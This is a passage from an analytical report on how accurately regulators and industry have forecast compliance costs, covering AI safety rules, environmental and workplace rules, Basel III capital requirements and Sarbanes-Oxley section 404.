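The chatbots may also have estimated a different quantity. The official 120 hours cover only the work that California's rule adds to existing law, but a chatbot asked how long compliance takes could easily give the time for a full assessment. A full assessment could take 500 hours even if the rule added only 120. A better test would have chatbots estimate the cost of older rules whose real costs are known, though those costs might appear in the chatbots' training data.

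Rinehart's conversion of the hours into money has a separate problem. He put the ten-year cost of the California risk assessments, if every firm had to do them, at $7.6 billion to $12 billion. His own method gives $354 million in the first year and 15% to 30% of that in each of the next nine, which totals about $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion at his 2% discount rate. His other totals based on the official hours are also about ten times too high. His range for this one small part of the package includes the agency's estimate for the whole package, $9.7 billion.

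### The newest rules

Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for the newest rules on frontier developers, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. There also seems to be no figure for how much the EU's digital simplification package would save frontier developers, or for what they will pay for the outside audits that AI companies agreed with the White House in 2026.

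The nearest comparisons for the audits are estimates for other kinds of review. The Future Society put the cost of an outside evaluation of one model at €101,162 to €410,201, and Behnke and colleagues assumed $362,500 for the first cybersecurity audit of a company with more than $1 billion in revenue and no existing security framework. An AI safety audit could cost several times as much, since auditors have less experience with it and may need to examine a company's unreleased models. Even at ten times the price, a few million dollars would matter little to a company that spends billions on computing, unless the audit delayed a release.

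## Did forecasts overstate the cost of environmental and workplace rules?

Almost no cost forecasts for AI safety can be checked against outcomes, but dozens can be for environmental and workplace rules. Regulators in those fields overestimated total costs more often than they underestimated them, partly because many rules achieved less than planned. The evidence of a general bias is weaker than a simple count of overestimates and underestimates would suggest. Industry's forecasts had larger errors than regulators' forecasts.

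### Twenty-five forecasts checked

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) made the comparison that later researchers cite most, in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*. They looked for rules with both a regulator's cost estimate made in advance and a reasonably detailed estimate made afterward, and found 25. Ten came from the EPA, eight from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates US workplaces, and seven from California, Canada, Norway and Singapore.

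They called a forecast accurate if the later figure fell within the forecast's own range or within 25% of a single-figure forecast. This standard favors forecasts with wide ranges and ignores errors that cancel out. Ontario's forecast for a water-monitoring rule counts as accurate, at C$43.6 million against an actual C$50.9 million, although it was more than three times the actual cost for metal mining and only about half the actual cost for electric power.

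| Forecast of | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Cost per unit of pollution removed | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Amount of pollution removed | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

According to the paper's abstract, forecasts of total cost were too low for 6 rules, but the results table and the rule-by-rule notes both give 2. Six is the number of rules for which forecasts of cost per unit were too low. The published version, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000), covers 28 rules. Forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 of them and too low for 3.

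### Total cost and cost per unit

The total cost of a pollution rule is the amount of pollution it removes multiplied by the cost per unit. A forecast can be right about one of these two factors and badly wrong about the other.

Harrington and colleagues use an imaginary industry to show how a forecast can be right about total cost but wrong about unit cost. Each of 100 plants is thought to emit 100 units of pollution a day. A rule cuts each plant's emissions to 25 units, and each plant is expected to spend $200,000 on complying. The forecast is therefore $20 million to remove 7,500 units a day, or about $2,670 per unit. Suppose the plants had actually been emitting only 50 units each but still had to spend $200,000. The total is still $20 million, but the rule removes only 2,500 units a day, at $8,000 each, about three times the forecast.

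The opposite can happen when firms disobey. If half the plants ignored the rule, the total cost would fall to $10 million, but the cost per unit would not change. Anyone who compared only the totals would conclude that the regulator had overstated the cost by a factor of two. But as Harrington and colleagues point out, society also gets less when firms don't comply, and in this example it would get half the benefit.

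Forecasts of unit cost for the 18 EPA and OSHA rules were too high for six rules, too low for six and accurate for six, which shows no sign of bias. But OSHA overestimated how much its rules would reduce workers' exposure in five of eight cases and never underestimated it. Much of the federal agencies' tendency to overstate total cost therefore came from overstating what their rules would achieve. State and foreign regulators, by contrast, overestimated unit cost for six of their seven rules.

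### Why the forecasts were wrong

The usual explanation for high forecasts is innovation, which regulators seldom allow for, partly because they often have to show that firms can comply using existing technology. In the 1970s OSHA's technical consultant put the cost of a limit on vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, at $1 billion. Within a year of the rule, a company was selling a process that removed much more of the gas during production, and the actual cost was between $228 million and $278 million. Sometimes the innovation is simple. Officials estimated that a limit of 0.5 parts per million on the chemical hexachlorobenzene would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but the farmers took precautions and had to destroy only three.

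However, a high forecast can itself give firms time to innovate. If industry predicts ruinous costs and the regulator postpones the rule for several years, firms may find a cheaper way to comply before it starts. The forecast will then look far too high, even if it was about right for a rule that took effect immediately. Innovation can also fail to happen. OSHA expected new smelting technology to reduce workers' exposure to lead, but the one US smelter that used one of the new processes went bankrupt.

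Harrington and colleagues point out that innovation alone doesn't easily explain why forecasts would overstate the cost of rules, because public construction and weapons projects usually cost more than forecast, although their builders can use new technology too. Incentives probably account for some of the difference. An agency and its contractor both want a project approved, so they have reason to keep the estimate low, while firms facing a new rule have reason to complain that it will be expensive.

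A cost forecast can be far off if its baseline is wrong, even when the technology works as expected. OSHA's consultant roughly doubled the estimated cost of a 1972 asbestos rule by assuming that workers were breathing in much more asbestos than they were. For a rule on cotton dust, OSHA forecast that textile manufacturers would spend $280 million a year, but they spent about $83 million. The agency had overcounted the workers affected and had not foreseen that foreign competition would push the industry to buy modern machinery, which happened to produce less dust.

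Other rules cost less than forecast because firms did not fully comply. OSHA's consultant predicted that three steel companies would spend about $91 million to meet a rule on coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking. The companies spent $5 million to $7 million, largely because they did not do everything the rule required. Lead smelters and other plants were forecast to spend $150 million on equipment but spent $20 million. They kept spending down by giving workers protective gear and improving hygiene, and the air in the plants was still over the legal limit 16 years later. Harrington and colleagues found 12 overestimates of total cost and flagged four as cases where compliance differed substantially from what the regulator had expected.

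Sometimes a regulator weakens a rule without updating the cost forecast. US federal agencies often make changes days before they publish a final rule, without involving their economists. An earlier study of 12 EPA rules found cost-saving changes during the drafting of every one. Harrington and colleagues believe many such changes never reach the final estimate, though they admit their evidence is anecdotal. California's privacy agency, by contrast, recalculated its cost estimate when it narrowed its rules in 2025.

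Regulators also publish maximum costs as if they were best estimates. The EPA office that limited industrial wastewater told the researchers that it normally aimed for an upper bound, which is safer in court. Many laws have the same effect because they require the regulator to identify a technology that can meet the standard. The regulator estimates the cost of that technology, but firms will use it only if they can't find anything cheaper. Firms also contribute to overestimates, though not necessarily on purpose. When a regulator asks what compliance would cost, it is easiest for them to quote the price of equipment already on the market, because money spent designing something better would be wasted if the rule changed.

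Finally, people mostly correct the forecasts that are too low, because firms have every reason to complain about those. Suppose that out of 100 draft forecasts, 40 are too high, 40 are too low and 20 are right. If firms get half of the low ones corrected, 40 forecasts will still be too high and only 20 too low, even though the regulator's staff had no bias. OSHA forecast that a rule on formaldehyde would cost metal foundries $11.4 million a year. The actual cost was $6 million, because foundries could use existing low-formaldehyde materials that OSHA had overlooked. Harrington and colleagues think somebody would probably have caught the mistake if it had made the rule look too cheap.

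### The price of sulphur dioxide

The most famous example of an inflated forecast comes from the US programme to reduce sulphur dioxide, a main cause of acid rain, though the size of the error depends on whose forecast is compared with which later figure. In 1997 Carol Browner, who then ran the EPA, testified that industry had expected emission permits to cost about $1,500 each and that they were selling for less than $100. Public Utilities Fortnightly, a trade magazine, objected that the initial estimates for the full programme were only $225 to $500 per ton.

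Congress created the programme in 1990 and capped power companies' sulphur dioxide emissions at about half their 1980 level. Each permit, called an allowance, lets its owner emit one ton of the gas, according to EIA's *Electric Utility Phase I Acid Rain Compliance Strategies*. A company that could cut emissions cheaply could sell its spare allowances to one that couldn't, or save them for later years. Phase I ran from 1995 to 1999 and covered large generating units with high emission rates, according to Ellerman's *Lessons from Phase 2 Compliance with the U.S. Acid Rain Program* (2003). Phase II began in 2000 and covered many more units.

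*Cost Savings, Market Performance, and Economic Benefits* (Burtraw 1998) collects the successive forecasts and converts them to 1995 dollars. In the table, a "scrubber" is equipment that removes sulphur from a plant's exhaust gases.

| Year | Source of the estimate | Policy | Annual cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Industry | Scrubbers at the 50 dirtiest plants | 11.5 |
| 1983 | Government | Scrubbers at the 50 dirtiest plants | 7.9 |
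| 1986 | Industry | Average emission rate for each company | 7.5 |
| 1986 | Government | Average emission rate for each company | 3.4–6.2 |
| 1990 | Consultants for the EPA | Allowance trading | 1.9–5.5 |
| 1998 | Economists, including Burtraw | Allowance trading | 1.0 |

Industry's estimate was 46% above the government's in 1983 and 21% above the top of the government's range in 1986. Congress never passed the 1983 or 1986 proposals, so much of the gap between the $11.5 billion and the $1.0 billion comes from comparing an expensive policy with a cheap one, not from forecasting error. Industry did get one prediction wrong even on a fair comparison. In its 1986 study, it predicted that the price of low-sulphur coal would rise as more plants burned it, but the price fell under the programme.

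The 1990 forecast is the best one for judging the EPA, because its consultants were working from something close to the final law. It was about two to five times the 1998 figure. But the 1998 figure was itself a projection for 2010, made before Phase II had started, so this comparison is between two forecasts.

The study behind the 1998 figure also used its model to show why the estimates fell. With the fuel prices and technology of 1989, the model put the cost of removing the last and most expensive ton at $560. This is just below the EPA consultants' range of $579 to $760, so the 1990 forecast was sensible given what people knew at the time. The cost fell to $436 with the prices and technology of 1995, and to $291 with the study's preferred assumptions about the years to 2010, which included further technical progress.

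Since 1990, deregulated railways had cut the cost of carrying low-sulphur coal from the western states. Scrubbers removed about 95% of the sulphur instead of the expected 80–85%. Engineers found that older boilers could burn a mixture with 40% low-sulphur coal, when the forecasts had assumed 5%. Because of the cheaper coal, emissions would have fallen by about two million tons even without the programme, so part of the apparent saving was a mistake in the baseline. Trading itself had a smaller effect than its supporters suggest. In the 1998 estimates, a uniform emission limit for every plant would have cost $1.8 billion a year, less than the low end of the 1990 forecast for a programme with trading.

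Browner also erred by comparing the 1997 price of an allowance with the long-run cost of cutting emissions. Companies could save allowances for later use, so the price in the 1990s should have equalled the discounted value of the expected cost in 2010. Burtraw calculated that discounting reduces that cost by about two-thirds, which lowers the EPA consultants' forecast of $579–$760 to roughly $190–$250. Allowances actually traded at around $125, so the forecast was up to twice the actual price, not fifteen times.

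In the 1990s, researchers could observe costs only for Phase I of the programme, and the EPA's forecast for that phase was good. Its consultants had predicted $450 million to $860 million a year, and two later studies put the cost in 1995 at $726 million and $832 million. Harrington and colleagues classed the forecast of total cost as accurate and the forecast of unit cost as too high. The second classification is debatable, because one of the later studies estimated the cost of the last ton at $180, against a forecast of $199–$226, and that gap is within their own 25% margin. Only the allowance price suggests a larger error.

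### Industry's forecasts against the regulator's

California's standard for low-emission cars allows a cleaner comparison, because the state and the car industry both forecast the cost of the same rule. In 1990 the state's air regulator predicted that the technology would add $170 to the price of an average car, and in 1994 it lowered this to $114. The industry estimated $788. The actual figure was $83, according to the regulator's own survey in 1998. The regulator's first forecast was about double that figure, and the industry's was more than nine times as high as the actual figure.

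Other evidence also suggests that forecasts overstated costs, though less clearly. A 1980 study of pollution-control spending, summarised by Harrington and colleagues, found that the EPA's forecasts ranged from 26% below reported spending to 156% above it, and that industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. In 1997 the economist Hart Hodges examined 12 environmental and workplace rules, focusing on industry's forecasts. The forecasts for all 12 rules were too high, and for 11 they were more than double the later figure. Some of these later figures were revised forecasts rather than actual costs, so the size of the error is uncertain.

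An inflated industry forecast can also raise the regulator's own cost estimate. Agencies get much of their data from the firms they regulate, often through trade associations or consultants who used to work in the industry. Even when officials distrust an industry figure, they usually have to explain why theirs is so much lower, and this puts some pressure on them to raise it.

### What later reviews found

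In 2018, Morgenstern published 34 comparisons of forecasts with outcomes, which suggested a "slight tendency" to overestimate both costs and benefits. Only 12 concerned costs. Ten of those forecasts were too high and two were too low. That count makes the tendency look more than slight, but five of the ten overestimates came from one study of energy standards for household appliances, and four came from another of a water-treatment loan programme in four states. If each study is counted once, three found overestimates and two found underestimates. In the other 22 comparisons, which concerned benefits, ten forecasts were too high, six were too low and six were accurate.

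The appliance study also tends to exaggerate the forecasting error. It compared forecast prices with the prices shoppers later paid, but did not adjust for technical progress that would have made appliances cheaper without any standard.

One of the two underestimates was for the EPA's renewable fuel standard, which required oil refiners to blend increasing amounts of biofuel into petrol and diesel, and let them comply by buying credits. In 2013 the price of these credits, which is an upper limit on the cost per gallon, was as much as 15 times the EPA's estimate. The agency did allow for innovation in its forecast, assuming that companies would soon make large amounts of cheap ethanol from grass and farm waste. It also assumed that petrol would cost almost twice as much as ethanol by 2022. Neither happened, so the forecast was far too low.

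The other underestimate was the forecast for Phase II of the sulphur dioxide programme, though that verdict depends on what the costs are compared with. A 2002 study found that nearly a quarter of generating units were not using their cheapest method of compliance, partly because of state politics. Morgenstern compared the units' costs with those of an ideal market in which every unit used its cheapest method, and concluded that the forecast had been too low. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) drew on the same study and others, compared the costs with the EPA's predictions, and concluded that the forecast of unit cost had probably been too high.

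Fraas and colleagues reviewed 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 EPA rules and declined to say whether the agency's forecasts are generally too high or too low. The studies gave evidence about total cost for only three rules. The forecasts for two of them were probably too high, and the forecast for the third, Phase I of the sulphur dioxide programme, was about right. Unit-cost forecasts were probably too high for at least some firms under four rules, and too low under two. Studies of two other rules were inconclusive.

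Their findings about causes are firmer. For 10 of the 13 rules, firms complied differently than the EPA had expected. The agency got the baseline wrong for eight rules and misjudged innovation for six. For example, it expected most plants to meet a rule on car-painting fumes by installing expensive equipment to clean their exhaust air. Manufacturers mostly switched to different paint instead, often at all their plants at once. The agency had known that new paint would be cheaper, but not how far companies had already got in developing it.

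Some of these errors made the forecast too low. When the EPA limited pollution from railway locomotives, fuel prices rose well above its forecast and made compliance more expensive for some types of engine. In an Arizona programme that tested and repaired cars with dirty exhausts, the repairs were less effective, wore off sooner and saved drivers less fuel than the EPA had promised.

### Simpson's objection

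Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, argued that researchers had been using the wrong tests. They counted how many forecasts were too high, or they divided each forecast by the later cost and averaged the ratios, but an unbiased forecaster can fail both tests.

Suppose that a certain kind of rule costs $50 million with probability 0.8 and $300 million with probability 0.2. The best forecast is the average:

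0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 300 = 100

This forecast of $100 million is unbiased. Over five typical rules, the regulator would predict a total of $500 million, and the actual total would be four times 50 plus 300, which is also $500 million. But the forecast is too high 80% of the time. The average ratio of forecast to outcome is

0.8 × (100/50) + 0.2 × (100/300) ≈ 1.67

which looks like an overestimate of 67%. The ratio misleads because a low outcome can make it very large, while a high outcome can only push it towards zero. Dividing the outcome by the forecast avoids the problem, since 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 is exactly 1.

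The count is misleading only when costs are skewed, with many modest outcomes and a few very expensive ones. Simpson gave good reasons to expect skewed costs. Total cost is a product, such as the cost per plant times the number of plants, and it becomes very large when both are high. If each of two numbers is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their product averages 0.25 but is below that about 60% of the time. Innovation could have a similar effect if firms usually find a cheap solution but occasionally find none.

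Simpson instead plotted later costs against forecasts and fitted a straight line. If forecasts are unbiased, the line should have a slope of 1 and an intercept of zero. For 18 rules, the slope was 0.948, with a standard error of 0.084, and the intercept was close to zero. Simpson therefore could not reject the hypothesis that forecasts are unbiased.

This is weak support for regulators, because the data are consistent with any slope from about 0.77 to 1.13. Eight of the 18 rules were Dutch and only one was the EPA's, because most published comparisons lacked usable totals. Simpson acknowledged in the journal version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), that failing to reject a hypothesis with limited and noisy data is not a strong argument for accepting it.

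### How much evidence of bias is left?

Simpson's objection greatly weakens the evidence from simple counts. Rules that use economic incentives, such as tradable permits or road tolls, had looked like the clearest case of bias, because Harrington and colleagues found that forecasts overstated costs for seven of the eight in their sample. But if each forecast had an 80% chance of being too high, as in the example above, an unbiased forecaster would overstate costs for at least seven of eight rules about half the time. The eight are also not independent, since they include both phases of the sulphur dioxide programme and two halves of a single permit scheme in California.

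The objection holds only if a few rules that turn out very expensive offset the many that turn out cheap. Harrington and colleagues found no such expensive rules in their sample. Their two underestimates of total cost were for small rules, and overestimates were more common among large ones. This pattern is better evidence of bias than the count of 12 overestimates to 2 underestimates. But a sample of 25 rules could easily miss rare exceptions. The renewable fuel standard, which came later, is the kind of exception Simpson's argument depends on.

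Larger samples and comparisons of total spending suggest at most a modest bias. A 2005 review by the US Office of Management and Budget, which Simpson describes, found 16 forecasts too high, 12 too low and 12 accurate. In the Netherlands, forecasts for eight environmental rules added up to about €12 billion, 13% more than the total calculated later. Adding up costs avoids the problem with ratios, though a few large rules can dominate the total.

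Some causes of error are themselves evidence of bias. A regulator's estimates will be too high on average if it publishes an upper bound as its main estimate, or if it hears objections only when its estimates are too low. Harrington and colleagues documented the first at one EPA office and argued plausibly that the second occurs, but nobody has measured how much either adds to a typical forecast.

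The evidence that industry's forecasts were too high is much stronger. If 11 out of every 12 rules cost less than half of what industry predicted, the twelfth would have to cost at least 6.5 times its forecast for the forecasts to be right on average. In Hodges's sample, the twelfth rule also cost less than predicted. Selection could explain some of this, since researchers are drawn to forecasts that were badly wrong, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

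For a single rule, the inaccuracy of regulators' forecasts matters more than any average bias. In Simpson's 18 cases, forecasts ranged from about a fifth of the later cost to 11 times that cost. Halving every forecast to correct for bias would have improved the vinyl chloride forecast, but the peak cost of the renewable fuel standard would have been 30 times its forecast instead of 15 times.

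## Did forecasts overstate the cost of financial rules?

Forecasts have overstated the cost of some financial rules and understated the cost of others. In 2010 the banking industry predicted that new capital rules and related reforms would cost the major economies about 3% of their output, which now looks far too high. In 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, estimated that a rule on accounting controls would cost each company $91,000 a year, but many paid more than ten times that.

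### Two forecasts for Basel III

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have put in plus the profits it has kept. It absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Basel III, which international bank supervisors agreed on in 2010 after the financial crisis, requires banks to hold more capital. Its main requirement is that common equity, the best-quality capital, equal at least 7% of a bank's assets (a 4.5% minimum plus a 2.5% buffer), with riskier assets counted more heavily.

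The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a global association of financial firms, forecast that a two-point rise in capital requirements, combined with other reforms, would leave output in the United States, the euro area and Japan 3.1% lower after five years than without these changes. Modellers at central banks, regulators and international institutions produced the official forecast. The Macroeconomic Assessment Group's *Assessing the macroeconomic impact of the transition to stronger capital and liquidity* (2010) estimated a loss of 0.19% of GDP for each point of extra capital, or 0.38% for two points, about an eighth of the industry's figure.

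In its final report, the Macroeconomic Assessment Group calculated that banks needed only 1.3 more percentage points to get from 5.7% to 7%, and forecast a loss of 0.22% after nearly nine years. HousingWire reported that the IIF's later update still put the loss at 3.2% over five years, with 7.5 million fewer jobs, for a slightly larger group of economies.

### Where the gap came from

Both forecasts assume that capital costs banks more than debt, so banks charge borrowers more, and borrowers then spend and invest less. The official group illustrated this with a simple bank that pays 5% on its deposits and debt and 15% to its shareholders. Replacing one point of debt with capital raises its funding cost by

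1% × (15% − 5%) = 0.10% of assets.

Loans make up two-thirds of the bank's assets, so it has to raise loan rates by 0.15 percentage points to recover the cost. The group estimated with its models that this would lower GDP by roughly 0.15%, before adding spillovers from other countries.

The IIF expected loan rates to rise much more than the official forecast did, which accounts for most of the gap between the two. A draft of *Estimating the Costs of Financial Regulation* (Elliott and Santos 2012), a study for the International Monetary Fund, gives the IIF's average increase as 3.62 points, and 4.68 points in the United States. A one-point rise in loan rates lowers GDP by a little under 0.9% in the IIF's forecast and by about 1% in the official one, so the forecasts differ little on the effect of higher loan rates on the economy. These figures give little support to Elliott and Santos's view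 that the IIF exaggerated that effect too.

The IIF forecast high loan rates partly because it expected shareholders to demand a higher return. It thought governments would be less willing to rescue banks, and that banks would have to sell a great many new shares. A bank has to pay the higher return on all its capital, including what it already had. Suppose the simple bank goes from 6% capital to 7% and its shareholders start to demand 20% instead of 15%. Loan rates then have to rise by nearly 0.7 percentage points, compared with 0.15 if the required return stays at 15%. Many economists expect the required return to fall, since a bank with more capital is safer and its investors should accept less. If it fell to 14%, loan rates would rise by less than 0.05 points.

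The IIF also assumed that without new rules, banks would return to the thin capital they held before the crisis. Elliott and Santos objected that the crisis had badly frightened bankers and investors, who would have wanted more capital anyway. By their reasoning, the IIF had left out the business-as-usual adjustment and attributed to regulation the cost of a change that markets would have forced. They also thought banks could cut their own expenses more than the IIF assumed. Their later paper, *Assessing the Cost of Financial Regulation* (Elliott and Santos, 2012), estimated that loan rates would rise in the long run by only 0.28 percentage points in the United States, 0.18 in Europe and 0.08 in Japan.

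Assumptions about central banks matter less. In the official group's final set of models, the loss for each point of capital fell from 0.18% to 0.11% if the central bank cut interest rates in response to the slowdown. In models where banks also tightened their lending standards, it fell from 0.21% to 0.14%. These reductions of 30% to 40% are substantial, but they can't explain an eightfold gap. The group also admitted that central banks had less room to help when interest rates were already very low.

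Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, forecast a loss of 0.75% of GDP, between the other two forecasts. The table in Elliott and Santos's draft shows almost the same rise in loan rates for the OECD and official forecasts, 0.51 and 0.52 points, but a much smaller effect on growth in the official one. The table seems to combine the official rise in loan rates for four points of capital with the official growth effect for one point. For four points, the official method gives a loss of 0.76%, close to the OECD forecast.

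### What happened to lending

Banks raised far more capital than the official forecast assumed. Stephen Cecchetti, who had chaired the official group, wrote in a 2014 column for VoxEU that the average capital ratio at the 102 largest banks rose from 5.7% at the end of 2009 to 10.2% at the end of 2013. That is a rise of 4.5 points in four years, while the forecast assumed 1.3 points over eight years. At the group's own rate of 0.19% of GDP per point, the actual rise should have cost about 0.86% of GDP, nearly four times the headline forecast. As with pollution rules, a forecast can be wrong about the quantity even if it is right about the cost per unit. The group had warned that banks might move faster or hold more than the minimum, but the headline forecast did not include this possibility.

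Cecchetti saw no sign of a large loss. In 15 large economies, the gap between what banks earned on loans and what they paid for funds was over 0.3 percentage points narrower in 2013 than its average for 2000–2007, and lending had grown. The euro area was an exception, as loans there became more expensive and scarcer. Cecchetti attributed this partly to supervisors there letting banks improve their capital ratios by reducing their assets instead of raising capital.

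This is good evidence against the IIF's prediction for loan rates. If regulation had raised American loan rates by almost five percentage points, the effect would have been obvious. It is much weaker evidence about the official forecast, because nobody knows how far margins would have narrowed without the rules. Cecchetti also had an obvious interest in the answer, and *Higher capital requirements didn't slow the economy* (2014), a Money and Banking blog post he co-wrote, concedes that easy monetary policy may have offset any harm and that the question still needed a proper statistical analysis.

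The Basel Committee's *Evaluation of the impact and efficacy of the Basel III reforms* (2022) gave a fuller analysis, using data on almost 200 banks from 2011 to 2019. It compared banks that started with weak ratios, and so had to improve the most, with banks that started with strong ones. In the main tests, low initial capital made no clear difference to how fast a bank's lending grew. Weak initial liquidity (a shortage of assets that a bank can quickly turn into cash) made a small difference. A bank whose liquidity ratio started 10 points lower had about 0.4% less lending two years later.

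The result depends on the start date. The main tests started from the date each country announced its rules. When the Committee started instead from the first data after the global announcement, banks with less capital had significantly slower loan growth. The Committee accepted that banks may have begun adjusting early, so its main tests may understate the effect. The Committee, which was evaluating its own rules, found no sign that the total supply of credit had suffered. But a comparison between banks can't detect a slowdown common to all of them, and the Committee had no data on loan rates, which both 2010 forecasts depended on.

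The Committee's findings on funding costs contradict the IIF more directly. Among about 65 listed banks, those that started with weaker ratios generally saw a larger fall in their cost of equity or debt, depending on which ratio was weak. Investors seem to have accepted lower returns from safer banks, as economists had predicted, instead of demanding higher ones.

*The costs and benefits of bank capital* (2019), an earlier review by a Basel Committee working group, compared another official study from 2010, on long-run costs, with later research. The 2010 study had assumed that investors would not lower their required returns. Most later studies that estimated this effect found that lower returns cancelled about half of the extra cost, so the official figure for loan rates was probably too high. The review said the 2010 estimate of the long-run loss, 0.09% of GDP per point of capital, had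 "held up reasonably well", but it was comparing that estimate with other models' results, not with measured outcomes.

The review also includes a historical test using data for 17 advanced economies from 1870 to 2013. The researchers drew 500 random samples of years without a banking crisis and checked whether better-capitalised banking systems had slower loan growth. They found a statistically significant slowdown in only 13 samples, fewer than the 25 or so that chance alone would produce at the threshold they used.

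The official forecast was that annual growth would be 0.03 percentage points lower for nearly nine years. That may well have been right, but it can't be confirmed because the effect is too small to detect in GDP statistics. The industry forecast effects large enough to test, and its prediction for loan rates was wrong.

The industry kept its influence after that failure. In 2023 US regulators proposed raising capital requirements for the largest banks by almost 20%, as part of the last stage of Basel III. Money and Banking reported in 2025 that the banks had opposed the proposal and effectively blocked the original version.

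### The $91,000 estimate

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 covers a company's internal controls, the routine checks that keep its accounts accurate, such as having a second person approve large payments. Managers must report every year on whether the controls work, under a rule set out in the SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003). An outside auditor must then give its own opinion. The SEC expected the rule to cost about $1.24 billion a year, or $91,000 per company, according to a report to Congress by the GAO, the US government's audit office.

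Companies soon reported much higher costs. Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, surveyed 217 companies after the first year and found an average cost of $4.36 million, 48 times the SEC's figure. This comparison is unfair to the SEC because the surveyed companies were large, with average revenue of $5 billion, while the SEC's average covered more than 13,000 companies of all sizes. The SEC had also estimated only the cost of management's report, not the auditor's fee. Without the $1.3 million that went to auditors, the surveyed companies' average was still about $3.1 million, or 34 times the SEC's estimate.

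Smaller companies give a better comparison. The consultancy CRA International, in a survey for the big audit firms, found that companies worth between $75 million and $700 million spent an average of $1.24 million in the first year, including auditors' fees. At that rate, 1,000 companies would have spent $1.24 billion, the SEC's estimate of the total. Several thousand had to comply in the first year, and many were much larger, so the SEC's estimates of both the total and the average were too low.

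The SEC's forecast missed the decision that most affected the cost, which the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the regulator of auditors, had not yet made. In 2004 the board issued Auditing Standard No. 2, its instructions for checking internal controls. Auditors applied it very cautiously, partly because they feared being sued or disciplined, and companies had to document and test far more controls than the SEC had expected. Some of the first-year expense also came from overdue work. US law had required listed companies to keep adequate accounting controls since 1977, but many had neglected them. A business-as-usual adjustment would exclude this overdue work from the rule's cost, as with California's risk assessments.

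In 2007 the SEC and the oversight board changed the instructions. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2009), managers could now concentrate on the controls that guard against a serious misstatement, and auditors could use more judgement about what to test. The SEC (2009) then surveyed companies about their costs before and after the change. The average cost for companies subject to both parts of section 404 fell by about a fifth, from roughly $2.9 million to $2.3 million.

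The guidance probably didn't cause the whole saving, because costs were already falling. In CRA's survey, they dropped by 44% at larger companies and 31% at smaller ones between the first year and the second, well before 2007. Companies had finished their initial paperwork and learned what auditors wanted. Even after the guidance, the average cost was about 25 times the $91,000 forecast, although the SEC's survey included auditors' fees and left out the smallest companies.

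Small companies never had to pay for the auditor's opinion. Financial Executives (2009) reported that the SEC had postponed the requirement several times for further study, because part of the audit's cost appeared to be fixed and would burden small firms more. In 2010 Congress exempted them permanently. The SEC's low estimate had helped the rule pass in 2003, but the actual costs later led Congress to narrow it.

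One explanation for high forecasts of environmental costs is that firms' complaints lead regulators to correct the low ones. The mistake also shows a limit to that explanation. Companies complained about the SEC's first draft estimate, and the SEC raised it, but not nearly enough. Nobody could object to an auditing standard that didn't exist yet. As Simpson argues about skewed costs, a few overruns of this size could cancel out many modest overestimates. The industry's record looks worse in finance, as it does for pollution rules, but one failed forecast by the IIF is too little evidence to judge how much to discount the next one.

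### Can anyone put a number on these rules?

John Coates, a law professor at Harvard, argued in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation* (2015) that analysts cannot produce precise and reliable figures for important financial rules. He examined six cases, including section 404, Basel III and the Volcker rule, which restricts banks' trading for their own profit. He found that the analysis in each case was a "guesstimate".

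Coates gave several reasons. A rule such as section 404 applies to nearly all large companies at once, so there is no good comparison group. Some researchers look at share prices instead, but they disagree about what the movements mean. Estimates of a capital rule's effect depend on the same kind of contestable models of the whole economy that central banks use to set interest rates. Financial behaviour also changes. A scrubber removes about the same share of sulphur regardless of the power company's view of the law, but a bank can move its lending out of a regulator's reach. Relationships estimated before a crisis may also not hold after it.

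The benefits of bank capital show how serious this is. The official method multiplies the reduction in the yearly chance of a crisis by the cost of a crisis. The 2010 study of long-run effects estimated that raising capital from 7% to 8% would cut the chance by 1.6 percentage points, and that a typical crisis costs 63% of a year's GDP:

1.6% × 63% ≈ 1.0% of GDP a year

This benefit is about eleven times the cost of 0.09%. But a Bank of England study covered by the 2019 review put the reduction in the chance of a crisis as low as 0.03 points and the cost of a crisis at 43% of GDP, which gives a benefit of about 0.01%. The studies differ partly because they start from different levels of capital and assume different safeguards. Still, the estimated benefit varies by a factor of nearly 80, so a more exact cost figure would do little to show whether the benefit exceeds the cost.

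Defenders of quantification reply that regulators have to weigh costs against benefits anyway, and that leaving out the numbers only hides how they did it. Eric Posner, a law professor, and Glen Weyl, an economist, add that critics once said the same about environmental rules, and that methods there improved because agencies had to use them. Finance also has plenty of data, already in money. Cass Sunstein, who oversaw regulatory review in the Obama White House, recommends a break-even calculation where the benefits are too uncertain to estimate. For bank capital, it is

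0.09% ÷ 63% ≈ 0.14%.

One more point of capital is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of a crisis by at least 0.14 percentage points. An expert can reasonably judge whether it does without knowing the exact benefit.

Coates accepts that agencies may weigh costs and benefits and publish rough figures. He mainly worries about judges enforcing these analyses, because an agency that has to defend a number in court will present its guesses as science. He is right about the danger, but the $91,000 estimate is a poor argument for doing without numbers, because the SEC had published it and everyone could see within two years how wrong it was.

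### When a court rejects the estimate

Judges had already begun to require such estimates. In 2010 the SEC adopted a rule that let shareholders who had held at least 3% of the voting shares for three years put their own board candidates on the company's ballot. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, and the US Chamber of Commerce sued. A federal appeals court in Washington struck down the rule in *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011).

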